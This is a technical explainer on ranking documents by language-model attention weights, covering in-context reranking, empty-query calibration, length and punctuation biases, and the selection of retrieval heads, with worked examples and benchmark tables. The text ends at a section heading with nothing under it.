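# Length and punctuation biases in how language models allocate attention

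## How attention works and how it is turned into a ranking

A large language model uses attention to combine information from different parts of its input. For each word it processes, the model computes weights for that word and the words before it, which determine how much each contributes to the result. Since 2023, researchers have also used these weights to rank documents. They add up the weights on each document in a long input and treat the total as a measure of the document's relevance to a question. However, the total also depends on factors other than relevance, which may include the document's length and punctuation.

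Suppose a user asks who recorded "Can't Help Falling in Love", and a program uses attention to rank two documents: a two-sentence passage naming Elvis Presley and an article five times as long about a different song. The long article may well rank first, even though only the short passage answers the question. Tran, Li and colleagues (2025) tested cases of this kind in *Contrastive Retrieval Heads for Improved Attention-Based Reranking*. They collected more than 4,000 examples from BEIR, a public set of search benchmarks, in which the relevant document was at most a fifth as long as the longest irrelevant one. Ranking by total attention placed the relevant document above the long irrelevant one in only 31% of the examples with Llama-3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, and 27% with Mistral 7B. GPT-4, which wrote out its ranking as text, got 67% right. GPT-4 is a much stronger model, which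 presumably explains part of the gap. But a score containing no information would favour the relevant document about half the time, so the difference in strength does not explain why the attention rankings fell so far below one half.

### Tokens, weights and heads

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. For example, Llama-3.1 splits "erstwhile" into "erst" and "while", and a full stop is usually its own token. The model represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a series of layers that each update them. Attention is the step in each layer that moves information between tokens. The other main step processes each token separately.

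*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) defined the form of attention on which current language models build. The model multiplies each token's vector by three matrices learned in training to produce the token's query, key and value vectors. (Every token has a query vector, including the tokens of the documents, so it is not the same as the query a user types into a search engine.) To score how strongly one token attends to another, the model takes the dot product of the first token's query vector and the second token's key vector, multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the products. It then divides the result by the square root of $d$, the number of entries in each of these two vectors. Without this division the scores would tend to grow with $d$, and Vaswani and colleagues suspected that very large scores slow down learning.

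The softmax function turns the scores into weights. If $z_j$ is the score for token $j$, its weight is

$$a_j = \frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_m e^{z_m}}$$

where the sum in the denominator runs over all the tokens that the attending token can see. The exponential makes every weight positive, and the division makes them sum to one.

A small example with invented numbers shows the calculation. The input consists of a passage, "Elvis sang.", and the first word of a question, "Who". That makes four tokens, one of them a full stop. Each vector has four entries, so the model divides by 2. These are the weights that "Who" gives to the four tokens:

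| Token | Dot product | Divided by 2 | Exponential | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elvis | 4 | 2.0 | 7.39 | 0.474 |
| sang | 2 | 1.0 | 2.72 | 0.174 |
| . | 3 | 1.5 | 4.48 | 0.288 |
| Who | 0 | 0.0 | 1.00 | 0.064 |
| Total | | | 15.59 | 1.000 |

The new vector for "Who" is the sum of the four value vectors, each multiplied by its weight. The full stop's value vector is multiplied by 0.288, but how much information this adds depends on what the vector contains.

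Since the weights sum to one, a token can gain attention only if others lose it. If the full stop's dot product rises from 3 to 5, its weight rises to 0.523 and the weight of "Elvis" falls from 0.474 to 0.317, although nothing about "Elvis" has changed. Some tokens, called attention sinks, draw a great deal of attention whatever they contain, which leaves less for the other tokens in the input.

Models that generate text also apply a causal mask, which stops a token from attending to later tokens. Vaswani and colleagues implemented the mask by setting the scores of later tokens to minus infinity before the softmax, which gives them a weight of exactly zero. In the example, "sang" can attend to "Elvis" and to itself but not to the full stop or to "Who". The output at position $i$ therefore depends only on tokens 1 to $i$, which *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) treats as a defining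 property of this family of models. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *HeadRank* that, for ranking, the documents have to come before the question in the input, because otherwise the question's tokens could not attend to them.

A real model repeats this calculation many times. Each layer has several attention heads, which work in parallel with different matrices and so produce different weights. Vaswani and colleagues used eight heads per layer and stacks of six layers. Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model used by several recent ranking systems, has 36 layers of 32 heads, according to *Re3Rank* (Yan, Murawaki and colleagues, 2026). Each of these 1,152 heads produces its own set of weights for every token in the input.

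### From weights to a passage score

A ranking needs one number per passage. Chen, Jiménez Gutiérrez and Su (2024) introduced the method that most later work follows, in-context re-ranking (ICR), in *Attention in Large Language Models Yields Efficient Zero-Shot Re-Rankers*. They gave the model an instruction, then all the candidate passages, then the user's query, and recorded the attention weights while the model processed the query. They assumed that the query's tokens would, on average, attend more strongly to relevant passages than to irrelevant ones.

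For every token in a passage, the method averages the weights it receives from the tokens of the query. It adds these averages over all heads and layers, and then adds up the results for all the tokens in the passage:

$$S(d_i) = \sum_{j \in d_i} \; \sum_{l=1}^{L} \sum_{h=1}^{H} \frac{1}{|I_Q|} \sum_{k \in I_Q} a_{j,k}^{l,h}$$

Here $d_i$ is the $i$-th passage and $j$ runs over its tokens. The model has $L$ layers with $H$ heads each, and $I_Q$ is the set of positions of the query's $|I_Q|$ tokens. $a_{j,k}^{l,h}$ is the attention weight from query token $k$ to passage token $j$ in head $h$ of layer $l$. $S(d_i)$ is the passage's attention mass, averaged over the query's tokens and summed over the heads in all layers. The full form of ICR also subtracts the scores the same passage receives under an empty query.

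To continue the example, suppose the whole query is "Who sang" and its second token gives weights of 0.30, 0.40 and 0.20 to the three tokens of the passage, with the remaining 0.10 staying within the query. Averaging over the two query tokens gives 0.387 for "Elvis", 0.287 for "sang" and 0.244 for the full stop. The passage therefore scores 0.918 in this head, and more than a quarter of that comes from the full stop. In Qwen3-4B, the method would repeat the sum for 1,152 heads and add the results. With forty passages in the input instead of one, the total attention would be divided among all the passages, the instruction and the query.

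### Re-ranking and nDCG@10

Search systems commonly work in two stages. A fast retriever selects a few dozen or a hundred candidates from the whole collection, often with BM25, a formula based on matching words. A slower and more accurate re-ranker then puts the candidates in order. When the results go to another language model, its input may include only the first few passages, so a relevant passage ranked too low may never be used.

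Before ICR, the usual way to re-rank with a large language model was to have it write out the order as a list of document numbers. RankGPT is the best-known method of this type. Writing the list takes time, and weaker models often get the format wrong. In Chen and colleagues' main comparison, Mistral 7B produced a correctly formatted ranking only 34% of the time. ICR avoids formatting errors because it computes the ranking from attention scores. It also needs only two runs through the model however many candidates there are, one of them for the empty query, and it cut the running time by more than 60% compared with RankGPT. However, ICR requires access to the model's internal weights, which in practice has meant using open-weight models.

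The standard measure of success is nDCG@10, short for normalized discounted cumulative gain over the top ten results. Kalervo Järvelin and Jaana Kekäläinen introduced the measure in 2002. Each of the first ten results earns credit for its relevance, and the credit shrinks further down the list:

$$\mathrm{DCG@10} = \sum_{p=1}^{10} \frac{rel_p}{\log_2(p+1)}$$

where $rel_p$ is the relevance grade of the result at position $p$. Dividing by the value for the best possible order gives a number between 0 and 1, which most papers multiply by 100. If a query has a single relevant passage, a system that places it first scores 100. In second place it earns 63, in fifth place 39 and in tenth place 29, and anywhere below that it earns nothing. One long irrelevant passage that slips in ahead of the right answer can therefore cost 37 points on that query.

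Averages over many queries change much less. In Chen and colleagues' experiments across eleven test collections, BM25's order scored 40.1, ICR with Llama-3.1 8B raised this to 49.1, and RankGPT with GPT-4o mini, a proprietary model, reached about 51. Every system did poorly on Tran and colleagues' short-against-long examples. Attention scores from Llama-3.1 8B, summed over all heads without the empty-query correction, scored only 10.8, while GPT-4's written rankings scored 30.1.

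### Where the practice began

In *Attention Sorting Combats Recency Bias In Long Context Language Models*, Peysakhovich and Lerer (2023) introduced the practice of ordering documents by attention as a way to get better answers from models with long inputs. They tested models with one-paragraph biographies of fictional people, which averaged about 165 tokens each. The model had to answer a question about one person from an input of up to about 180 biographies. The open models they examined attended most to text near the end, wherever the answer was. Even so, the biography with the answer received much more attention than an irrelevant one at the same position.

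Attention sorting exploits that difference. The model generates the first token of its answer, and the program records how much attention that token gives to each document, averaged over layers and heads. The program then reorders the documents so that those with the most attention come last, where the model attends best. A relevant document that starts far from the end may need more than one round to get there, so the procedure can be repeated. On inputs of 30,000 tokens, repeated sorting more than doubled the accuracy of the two models that had no special training in answering questions over long inputs.

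*Position Bias Correction Is Insufficient for One-Pass Attention Sorting* (Tang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a later replication largely produced by an automated research system, found the same dependence on the model. It compared one round of sorting with five. For a Llama 2 model with long-context training, one round raised accuracy from 73% to 95%, and further rounds added almost nothing. For a model with a severe preference for recent text, one round raised accuracy from 36% to 47%, and five rounds raised it to 71%. Correcting the scores for position closed only 37% of the gap between one round and five, so position was evidently not the only obstacle.

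These experiments show little about the effect of length, because every document was a single paragraph and none could have gained much from being longer than the rest. Peysakhovich and Lerer also describe the score in two ways. In the main text they sum attention over a document's tokens, but in one figure caption they average it. The two methods give nearly the same order for documents of similar length, but can give opposite orders for a two-sentence passage and a long article. Chen and colleagues chose the sum, and they replaced the single generated token with all the tokens of the query. In their tests on two collections, one of scientific claims and one of financial questions, using every query token instead of only the last raised the average nDCG@10 from 40.5 to 50.0 before any correction.

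### Two suspected biases

*ReAttn* (Tian, Mo and colleagues, 2026) lists longer documents and meaningless tokens such as punctuation among the things that attract too much attention. Length bias is the part of a passage's attention mass that comes from its number of tokens rather than its relevance. Punctuation bias is attention to punctuation marks that stays the same regardless of the query. The two are hard to separate in practice because longer passages normally contain more full stops.

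Researchers disagree about how serious the length and punctuation biases are. Chen and colleagues argued that their score "avoids the commonly seen length bias issue" because each query token's weights sum to one. That argument looks weak given Tran and colleagues' 31%, since a fixed total limits how much attention all the passages receive together but not how it is divided among them. On punctuation, Chen and colleagues found that Llama-3.1 8B attends heavily to titles, names and punctuation marks even when the query is empty, and they treated the marks as noise. Other researchers disagree, arguing that a model may use a full stop to store information about the sentence before it.

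Researchers also disagree about whether these errors are the ones most worth fixing. Tian and colleagues attribute more of the problem to passages that merely repeat the query's words and to a few tokens that tend to absorb most of the attention. Wang and colleagues think the main obstacle is that passages in the middle of the input receive nearly identical scores. The proposed remedies differ accordingly. Chen and colleagues subtract the attention measured under an empty query, Tran and colleagues keep only a few heads, and Wang and colleagues retrain the heads they select. Yan and colleagues also train the model, but they measure attention from a chain of reasoning, which a second model writes after reading the candidates, instead of from the question.

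## The case for correcting attention with an empty query

Attention weights can reflect relevance and still mislead if the model also gives some tokens a fixed amount of attention whatever the query is. Chen and colleagues measure that fixed amount by running the model a second time with "N/A" in place of the user's query. No passage is relevant to "N/A", so the attention a passage receives in the second run must have some other cause. Subtracting it from the attention in the first run should leave the part that reflects relevance.

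### Contextual calibration

The empty query comes from earlier work on a different problem. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) studied how GPT-3 performed tasks after seeing a few examples in the prompt. In a sentiment task, the prompt might label "Subpar acting." as negative and "Beautiful film." as positive, and then ask for the label of "Amazing." The results were so unstable that, with a small version of GPT-3, reordering the same examples could change the accuracy from 54%, close to chance, to 93%.

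GPT-3 favoured labels that appeared often in the prompt or near its end, as well as words that are common in general. These preferences mostly shifted all the probabilities in the same direction. With one prompt, the model rated far too many film reviews as probably positive, but it still tended to assign a higher probability of being positive to the positive reviews than to the negative ones. Raising the cut-off for "positive" from 50% to 68% gave an accuracy of 94%, so the main error was in the threshold.

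Finding the right cut-off normally takes labelled data. Zhao and colleagues estimated the shift without labels by putting "N/A" where the review should go. An unbiased model would give "N/A" a 50% probability of being positive, but GPT-3 gave it 61.8% in their example. They divided each label's probability by its probability under "N/A" and chose the label with the largest result. If GPT-3 rates a review as 60% positive, the positive label scores 0.60/0.618 = 0.97 and the negative label 0.40/0.382 = 1.05, so the corrected answer is negative. This correction raised the full-size GPT-3's accuracy from 44% to 74% when it sorted news articles into four topics without any examples.

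Subtracting the "N/A" probabilities gives the same answer as dividing by them when there are only two labels, but not always with more. Zhao and colleagues found that division worked better for classification, while subtraction worked better when the model chose from its whole vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. Chen and colleagues chose subtraction for attention weights, which seems sensible for an input with thousands of tokens because many of the weights are close to zero and dividing by them would give erratic results.

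### In-context re-ranking step by step

The prompt for in-context re-ranking (ICR) begins with an instruction to answer a question from the passages or, if the query is not a question, to find relevant information in them. The passages follow in reverse order, with the retriever's first choice last, next to the query. Chen and colleagues chose this order because it worked better in early trials. With Llama-3.1 8B, reversing the order raised nDCG@10 from 66.8 to 72.8 on TREC-COVID, a collection of questions about coronavirus research. It did not help on MuSiQue, a set of questions that each require several passages.

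While the model processes the query, the program scores each passage token by the attention it receives, but does not yet add up the scores within a passage. It then replaces the query with "N/A" and repeats the measurement. Because of the causal mask, passage tokens cannot attend to the query that follows them, so their key and value vectors are the same in both runs. The program keeps these vectors in memory, in the KV cache, so the model processes only the new ending in the second run. Chen and colleagues put the overhead at about 30%.

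Next comes the subtraction, token by token. If $s_{i,j}^{Q}$ is the score of token $j$ in passage $i$ under the real query and $s_{i,j}^{0}$ is its score under "N/A", the corrected score is

$$s_{i,j} = s_{i,j}^{Q} - s_{i,j}^{0}$$

The program then discards tokens with unusually negative scores and adds up the rest:

$$S(d_i) = \sum_{j \,:\, s_{i,j} > \mu_i - 2\sigma_i} s_{i,j}$$

Here $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are the mean and standard deviation of the corrected scores in passage $i$. A token counts only if its score is above $\mu_i - 2\sigma_i$. The result measures how much the passage's attention changes when a real query replaces the empty one.

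Suppose the query is "Who sang" and one passage consists of the five tokens "In Memphis, Elvis sang". With invented numbers for a single head, the scores might be:

| Token | Under "Who sang" | Under "N/A" | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| In | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Memphis | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| , | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| Elvis | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| sang | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Total | 0.34 | 0.22 | 0.12 |

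The comma has the highest score under both queries. It supplies 35% of the uncorrected total and none of the corrected one. Suppose a second passage, "Rain, wind, snow", also has five tokens. Its two commas score 0.15 each under both queries, and its three words score 0.10 together under the real query and 0.13 under "N/A". Without the correction, this passage would rank first, with 0.40 against 0.34 for the passage about Elvis. With the correction, it scores −0.03 and ranks second.

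In a real model, the comma's weights would probably not cancel exactly. Any attention the real query adds to "Elvis" must come from other tokens. If the query raises the scores of only a few tokens before the softmax, all the other weights shrink by the same proportion. A comma with a weight of 0.20 then loses twenty times as much as a word with a weight of 0.01. Simple subtraction can therefore turn a bonus for punctuation into a penalty, and a passage with many heavily weighted commas could score lower just for containing them.

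Removing unusually negative tokens limits this penalty. It has no effect in the five-token example, because none of five numbers can lie more than two standard deviations from their mean. But suppose a passage has twenty tokens, and nineteen have a corrected score of 0.02 while one, a comma, has −0.30. The mean is 0.004 and the standard deviation is about 0.07, so the cutoff of two standard deviations below the mean is about −0.14, and the program discards the comma. The passage then scores 0.38 instead of 0.08.

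This filter is also the only reason to subtract token by token. Without it, summing the differences between token scores gives the same result as subtracting one passage total from the other. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) describes a later method that reads selected heads and uses the simpler subtraction of passage totals. In 2026, Tian and colleagues kept both the token-level subtraction and the filter as the starting point for their own corrections.

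### Results from 2024

Chen and colleagues compared ICR with RankGPT, which has the model write out the ranking, on two small models of the time. Both methods reordered the top 100 passages from BM25. RankGPT worked through them in overlapping groups of twenty, whereas ICR took all of them at once. The scores are nDCG@10:

| Collection | Mistral 7B, RankGPT | Mistral 7B, ICR | Llama-3.1 8B, RankGPT | Llama-3.1 8B, ICR |
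|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC DL19 | 51.3 | 59.2 | 64.9 | 55.7 |
| TREC DL20 | 49.2 | 53.6 | 63.9 | 51.9 |
| TREC-COVID | 60.6 | 63.9 | 72.6 | 72.8 |
| NFCorpus | 31.0 | 33.2 | 33.7 | 34.7 |
| DBPedia-Entity | 32.9 | 31.4 | 41.4 | 35.3 |
| SciFact | 65.5 | 72.4 | 68.4 | 76.1 |
| SciDocs | 14.7 | 16.2 | 17.9 | 17.1 |
| FiQA | 24.1 | 31.0 | 31.5 | 38.1 |
| FEVER | 62.7 | 79.8 | 66.7 | 84.5 |
| Climate-FEVER | 16.7 | 20.6 | 22.7 | 23.1 |
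| NQ | 32.6 | 51.0 | 51.1 | 51.2 |
| Average | 40.1 | 46.6 | 48.6 | 49.1 |

With Mistral, ICR beat RankGPT on every collection except DBPedia-Entity, where queries are for particular people, places or things. Much of this lead came from RankGPT's trouble with formatting, since Mistral rarely wrote a usable list and RankGPT's average was no better than BM25's. The comparison is fairer with Llama-3.1, which wrote usable lists 99% of the time, and there ICR's average lead was only half a point. ICR lost on DBPedia-Entity, SciDocs and both TREC DL collections, the last two by 9 and 12 points. Chen and colleagues suspect that Llama-3.1's training included ranking data from the source of the TREC DL questions, which would help it write rankings and might distort its attention. They attribute the DBPedia-Entity loss mainly to passages that repeat the query's words.

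They also report that ICR leads RankGPT by 8.4 points with Llama. That average counts every query equally, so collections with many queries dominate it, and one collection, FEVER, accounts for much of the difference. If FEVER is left out and the other ten collections count equally, RankGPT leads by 1.2 points.

FEVER is nevertheless good evidence that attention can capture more than shared words. The task is to find passages that support or refute a claim, and ICR scored 84.5 with Llama, while RankGPT scored 80.1 with GPT-4o mini. When both methods used the same Llama model, ICR led by 9 points on claims that the evidence supports and by 26 points on claims that it refutes. A refuting passage often shares few words with the claim. For example, one claim named Krzysztof Kieślowski as the director of *Night of the Living Dead*. ICR ranked the passage about the film first, with high scores on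 the name of its real director, George A. Romero. RankGPT ranked that passage 28th and put a Polish film that Kieślowski did direct at the top.

ICR also did well on questions that require information from several passages. Chen and colleagues used three sets of such questions and measured the share of relevant passages that reached the top two and the top five. With Llama, ICR placed 62.9% in the top two and 71.6% in the top five, compared with 56.6% and 69.4% for RankGPT. On a stricter measure, how often all the relevant passages reached the top five, RankGPT did better on one of the three sets, 2WikiMultiHopQA, by 46.7% to 44.6%.

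### How much the correction adds

These comparisons test the whole method, so Chen and colleagues also removed parts of ICR to find out what the empty query contributes. They ran these tests with Llama-3.1 8B on two ordinary collections and two sets of multi-passage questions. The first three columns of scores show nDCG@10, and the last three show the percentage of relevant passages in the top five.

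| Version | SciFact | FiQA | Average | MuSiQue | 2WikiMultiHopQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full ICR | 76.1 | 38.1 | 57.1 | 55.9 | 72.6 | 64.3 |
| No empty query | 71.3 | 28.8 | 50.0 | 52.1 | 64.4 | 58.2 |
| Last query token only | 68.2 | 24.4 | 46.3 | 41.9 | 52.6 | 47.2 |
| Neither | 60.9 | 20.1 | 40.5 | 41.1 | 50.3 | 45.7 |

Without the empty query, the average fell by 7.1 points on the ordinary collections and by 6.1 on the multi-passage questions. (Chen and colleagues give the first loss as 9.3 points in their text, but that is the figure for FiQA alone.) The correction helped on all four datasets. It helped more when the program read the full query than when it read only the last query token, in which case the correction added 5.8 points on the ordinary collections and 1.5 on the multi-passage questions.

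Tran and colleagues later tested the correction on their examples that paired a short relevant document with a much longer irrelevant one. It raised the share of examples in which the relevant document scored higher from 31% to 59% with Llama-3.1 8B, and from 27% to 57% with Mistral 7B. The irrelevant document still scored higher in about four in ten examples, but the improvement strongly supports the view that an empty query can measure a real distortion, because a different group ran the test and targeted cases where raw attention did worst.

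Later tests of the complete method were less favourable. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* compared ICR with RankGPT on eleven collections, using the top 200 passages from BM25 and up to 512 questions per collection:

| Model | RankGPT | ICR |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 3B | 39.0 | 46.1 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 46.3 | 48.5 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 43.6 | 42.8 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 51.9 | 47.1 |

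Among the Llama models, RankGPT improved steadily with size, while ICR did slightly worse with 70 billion parameters than with 8 billion. ICR's advantage in 2024 may therefore have depended partly on how badly small models wrote rankings. Llama-3.1 70B is now an old model, and newer ones follow instructions much better.

Whether ICR improves a ranking also depends on the retriever that supplies the candidates. Tran and colleagues first used a dense retriever, which compares vectors that represent the meaning of texts instead of matching words. Its own ranking averaged 49.1 across fifteen collections. ICR with the empty-query correction raised the average to 50.2 with Llama-3.1 8B and 49.2 with Qwen3-4B, but lowered it to 47.9 with Mistral 7B. With a stronger retriever, whose ranking averaged 55.4, ICR with Llama lowered the average to 53.3.

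Some of this shortfall comes from the instruction rather than from attention. Tran and colleagues told the model to find relevant information in every collection, but some collections have a different task. In ArguAna, for instance, the task is to find counter-arguments. Telling the model to do that raised ICR's score with Llama from 42.5 to 50.2, although the retriever's order still scored higher, at 56.4.

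### The evidence on punctuation

The empty query clearly improves rankings, but it is much less clear that punctuation is the reason. Chen and colleagues show two passages with darker shading on tokens that receive more attention under "N/A". The example in the main text uses Llama-3.1 8B and a short passage about wars between India and Pakistan, and they point to heavy weight on titles, names and punctuation. The example in the appendix uses Mistral 7B and a passage about a hydroelectric station in Manitoba. The pattern is similar, but it also includes the passage's number in the list.

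Two shaded passages show that such attention occurs, but not how common or large it is. Chen and colleagues do not report what share of the attention under "N/A" goes to punctuation, or whether a typical comma receives more than a typical word. The only pattern they average over many inputs is that passages at the beginning and end of the input receive more attention under "N/A" than those in the middle. The correction subtracts all these effects together, so the 7.1 points could come mostly from position and only slightly from punctuation.

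This gap weakens the case that punctuation bias is a major source of ranking errors, but it barely weakens the case for the method, which works without anyone knowing which tokens receive too much attention. A direct test would apply the subtraction to punctuation marks alone and compare the result with full ICR.

### What the subtraction may remove

Such a test would also help show whether the method removes useful information. If a full stop is unrelated to relevance, subtracting its attention under "N/A" loses nothing. But titles and names often indicate what a passage is about. A model may attend to the title "Elvis Presley" under an empty query for the same reason that the title matters when someone asks about Elvis.

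The softmax can make this drawback large in heads that already concentrate on one token. Suppose a query multiplies the exponential of one token's score by five and leaves the other tokens unchanged. If the token had 20% of the weight under "N/A", its weight rises to 56%, a gain of 36 points. If it already had 80%, its weight rises to 95%, a gain of 15 points. The token that started at 80% receives far more attention under the real query, but its corrected weight is less than half as large. A title that attracts attention in every situation could therefore rank below a passing mention elsewhere.

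Chen and colleagues' examples suggest that names often keep a high enough score after the subtraction. One MuSiQue question asks who was married to a leading speaker against slavery who also published an antislavery newspaper. Answering it takes one passage that identifies the publisher as Frederick Douglass and another about his second wife, Helen Pitts Douglass. The name "Frederick Douglass" does not appear in the question, yet it received above-average corrected scores in both passages. The gains on all four datasets in the ablation also imply that the subtraction removed more noise than signal there, though it could still have hurt results on individual queries, particularly where the title alone identifies the right passage.

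"N/A" may also introduce a bias of its own. *Batch Calibration* (2023) reports that when "N/A" replaces both texts in a task that asks whether one follows from the other, the model tends to answer yes, apparently because the texts are identical. The correction then subtracts a bias that the empty input created. ICR avoids this problem because it uses "N/A" only once, as the query. But the instruction still tells the model to answer a question or find information, and it is hard to know how that affects the model's attention when the query is "N/A".

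The choice of empty input mattered for GPT-3. In Zhao and colleagues' test on film reviews, accuracy was 66.5% without a correction, 69.1% with "the", 74.2% with "N/A" and 79.4% with "the man". Random strings of letters did about as well as "the man". Because the best input improved accuracy almost five times as much as the worst, Zhao and colleagues averaged three inputs in their main experiments: "N/A", an empty string and a placeholder for a missing word. ICR could average several empty queries too. Each would add roughly another 30% to the computation, since the program could reuse the passages' stored vectors.

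## The case for reading only a few attention heads

Subtracting the scores from an empty query removes unwanted attention after the program has added it up. Another approach is to leave out the heads that produce it. In-context re-ranking (ICR) sums attention over every head in the model (1,024 in Llama-3.1 8B) and counts them all equally. A head whose weights depend mainly on grammar or position still adds to each passage's total, and a long passage collects more of that attention than a short one. If only a few heads respond to the query's content, the program should read only those.

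### Heads that copy

According to *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, Wu and colleagues were the first to identify "retrieval heads", and they did so by looking for copying. They hid a short answer, the needle, in a long irrelevant text and asked the model a question about it. A head copies a token if its highest weight falls on that token in the needle at the moment the model writes the same token. The head's score is the share of the answer that it copies:

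$$\mathrm{score}(h) = \frac{|g_h \cap a|}{|a|}$$

Here $a$ is the set of tokens in the needle and $g_h$ is the set of tokens that head $h$ copies. A head that copies four of the needle's five tokens scores 0.8.

Copying is a narrow test of relevance. A passage can answer a question in different words, or refute a claim without repeating it, and a head that responds to such passages may never copy anything. When Tran and colleagues ranked documents with the eight best copying heads of Llama-3.1 8B, the average nDCG@10 on fifteen BEIR collections was 50.0, no better than the 50.2 for all heads. The benefit of reading fewer heads therefore depends on which heads are chosen.

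### Query-focused retrieval heads

*Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* replaces copying with a measure much closer to the ranking task. It scores a head by how much attention the query's tokens give to documents that people have marked as relevant:

$$\mathrm{QRscore}_h(q) = \sum_{d \in D^*} s^h(d)$$

$D^*$ is the set of relevant documents, and $s^h(d)$ is the attention mass that document $d$ receives in head $h$, averaged over the tokens of the query $q$. ICR uses the same attention mass, but here it is computed for a single head and only for the relevant documents. The method averages each head's score over a set of examples and keeps the highest-scoring heads, called QR heads. It keeps 16 heads in models with fewer than 10 billion parameters and 32 in a model with 70 billion parameters. Fewer than a hundred examples can be enough.

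Switching heads off shows whether the model needs them. Without its top 32 QR heads, about 3% of the total, Llama-3.1 8B failed the needle test almost completely. Switching off the top 32 copying heads did much less damage, even though Wu and colleagues had used the needle test to find them. Only eight heads appeared in both groups.

QR heads also ranked documents better than the full set of heads did. With the empty-query correction applied to both, the average score over eleven collections rose from 48.5 to 49.7 with Llama-3.1 8B and from 47.1 to 50.1 with the 70-billion-parameter version. ICR had fallen furthest behind written rankings with the larger model, and QR heads closed more than half of that gap.

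*DYSCO* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides further evidence from a task in which Qwen3-8B had to follow a path through a long list of links. As the input grew to 32,000 tokens, the model's accuracy on a single step fell from over 90% to about 20%. The QR heads still ranked the correct link among the top 5% at most steps, while randomly chosen heads did much worse. Attention to the correct link fell sharply even in the QR heads, but they could still rank it highly because a ranking depends only on order. Ye and colleagues then used the QR heads to pick out important tokens and strengthened attention to them in every head. This improved the model's results on two long-input benchmarks by up to 25% in relative terms, so the QR heads evidently carried information that the rest of the model was not using well.

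### Why attention to the relevant document is not enough

The QR score has a weakness. It counts only the attention that a head gives to relevant documents, whereas a ranking also depends on what the other documents receive. Suppose there are two documents and two heads, with these invented numbers:

| | Relevant document | Distractor | QR score | Contrastive score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.12 |
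| Head B | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.82 |
| Both heads | 0.50 | 0.55 | | |

Head A has the higher QR score, but it ranks the distractor first. Head B gives the relevant document less attention than head A does, yet ranks it first. Adding the two heads' attention totals also puts the distractor first, because head A's error is larger than head B's margin. Head A could produce its totals without responding to content. If the relevant document has 300 tokens and the distractor has 500, a head that gives every token a weight of 0.001 produces exactly 0.30 and 0.50.

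Tran and colleagues therefore score heads by contrast and call the best ones CoRe heads, for contrastive retrieval:

$$S_{\mathrm{CoRe}}(h) = \frac{e^{s^h(d^+)/t}}{e^{s^h(d^+)/t} + \sum_{d^- \in D^-} e^{s^h(d^-)/t}}$$

Here $d^+$ is the relevant document, $D^-$ is the set of distractors and $s^h$ is the attention mass, as before. The temperature $t$ controls how sensitive the score is to small differences. With $t = 0.1$, head A scores $e^3/(e^3 + e^5) = 0.12$ and head B scores $e^2/(e^2 + e^{0.5}) = 0.82$.

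Real models contain such pairs. Yan and colleagues found a head in layer 3 of Qwen3-4B that gave relevant passages 14.9% of its attention on average, and one in layer 15 that gave them 13.9%. However, relevant passages received only 18% of the attention that the layer-3 head gave to all the candidates, and only 30% for the layer-15 head. Ranking by the layer-3 head alone gave an nDCG@10 of 60.9, below the 64.1 of the retriever's original order. Ranking by the layer-15 head alone gave 70.1.

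The contrastive score solves this problem only if the temperature suits the model. With fifty documents in the input, each one usually receives much less attention than in the example. Suppose all the numbers are a tenth as large and another 48 documents receive nothing. With $t = 0.1$, head A scores 0.026 and head B 0.024, so the worse ranker scores higher again. With $t = 0.001$, head B scores almost 1 and head A almost 0. At a high temperature, the formula can behave much like the QR score.

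This probably explains a result for Mistral 7B, in which many heads attend strongly to both relevant documents and distractors. The heads that Tran and colleagues selected with a temperature of $t = 0.1$ averaged 48.8 on BEIR, about the same as QR heads, while those selected with $t = 0.001$ averaged 50.9. They chose the temperature for each model on a separate set of questions.

Simpler ways of comparing the documents did worse than the contrastive score. Heads selected by the difference between attention to the relevant document and attention to the distractors averaged 48.6 with Mistral and 49.8 with Qwen3-4B, while those selected by the contrastive score averaged 50.9 and 52.4. Selecting heads by the ratio of the two did nearly as well as the contrastive score with Mistral, at 50.6, but scored only 18.0 with Qwen. A head that gives almost no attention to the distractors can have a very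 high ratio even if it gives almost none to the relevant document.

### Finding the heads

To find CoRe heads, Tran and colleagues took 1,000 samples from the training set of Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries with answers in Wikipedia. Each sample had one passage with the answer and 49 "hard negatives", passages that a retriever ranked in its top 100 for the query but that were not the labelled answer. They dropped any negative that the retriever scored as more similar to the query than the answer passage was, because it might be an unlabelled correct answer. They then averaged each head's contrastive score over the samples and kept the eight highest-scoring heads, fewer than 1% of the total. The search took less than an hour on one GPU.

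The CoRe heads are mostly in the middle of the model. In Llama-3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, they are in layers 8 to 14, counting from zero. The top eight QR heads are in layers 13 to 20, and the copying heads are scattered from layer 5 to layer 27. Three CoRe heads are also QR heads, but no CoRe head is also a copying head. The layers above the selected heads don't affect the ranking, so the program can skip much of the model. Removing the last half of the layers cut memory use by about 40% and running time by 20%, while Llama's and Mistral's rankings stayed almost as accurate.

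Would a different sample have produced different heads? Tran and colleagues prove that the search recovers the true top heads with a probability of at least

$$1 - 2|\mathcal{H}|\, e^{-N\Delta^2/2}$$

where $|\mathcal{H}|$ is the number of heads, $N$ is the number of samples and $\Delta$ is the gap between the true average scores of the last head kept and the first one left out. With 1,024 heads and 1,000 samples, $\Delta$ would have to be about 0.15 to guarantee a 95% chance. The measured gap between the eighth and ninth heads was at most 0.006, so the theorem guarantees nothing here.

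The experiments are more reassuring. In Llama, the sets of eight heads selected using two separate draws of 1,000 samples had 7.3 heads in common on average. Searching with biomedical, financial or fact-checking data instead of Natural Questions changed the average BEIR score by at most 0.3 points.

### What the selected heads gain

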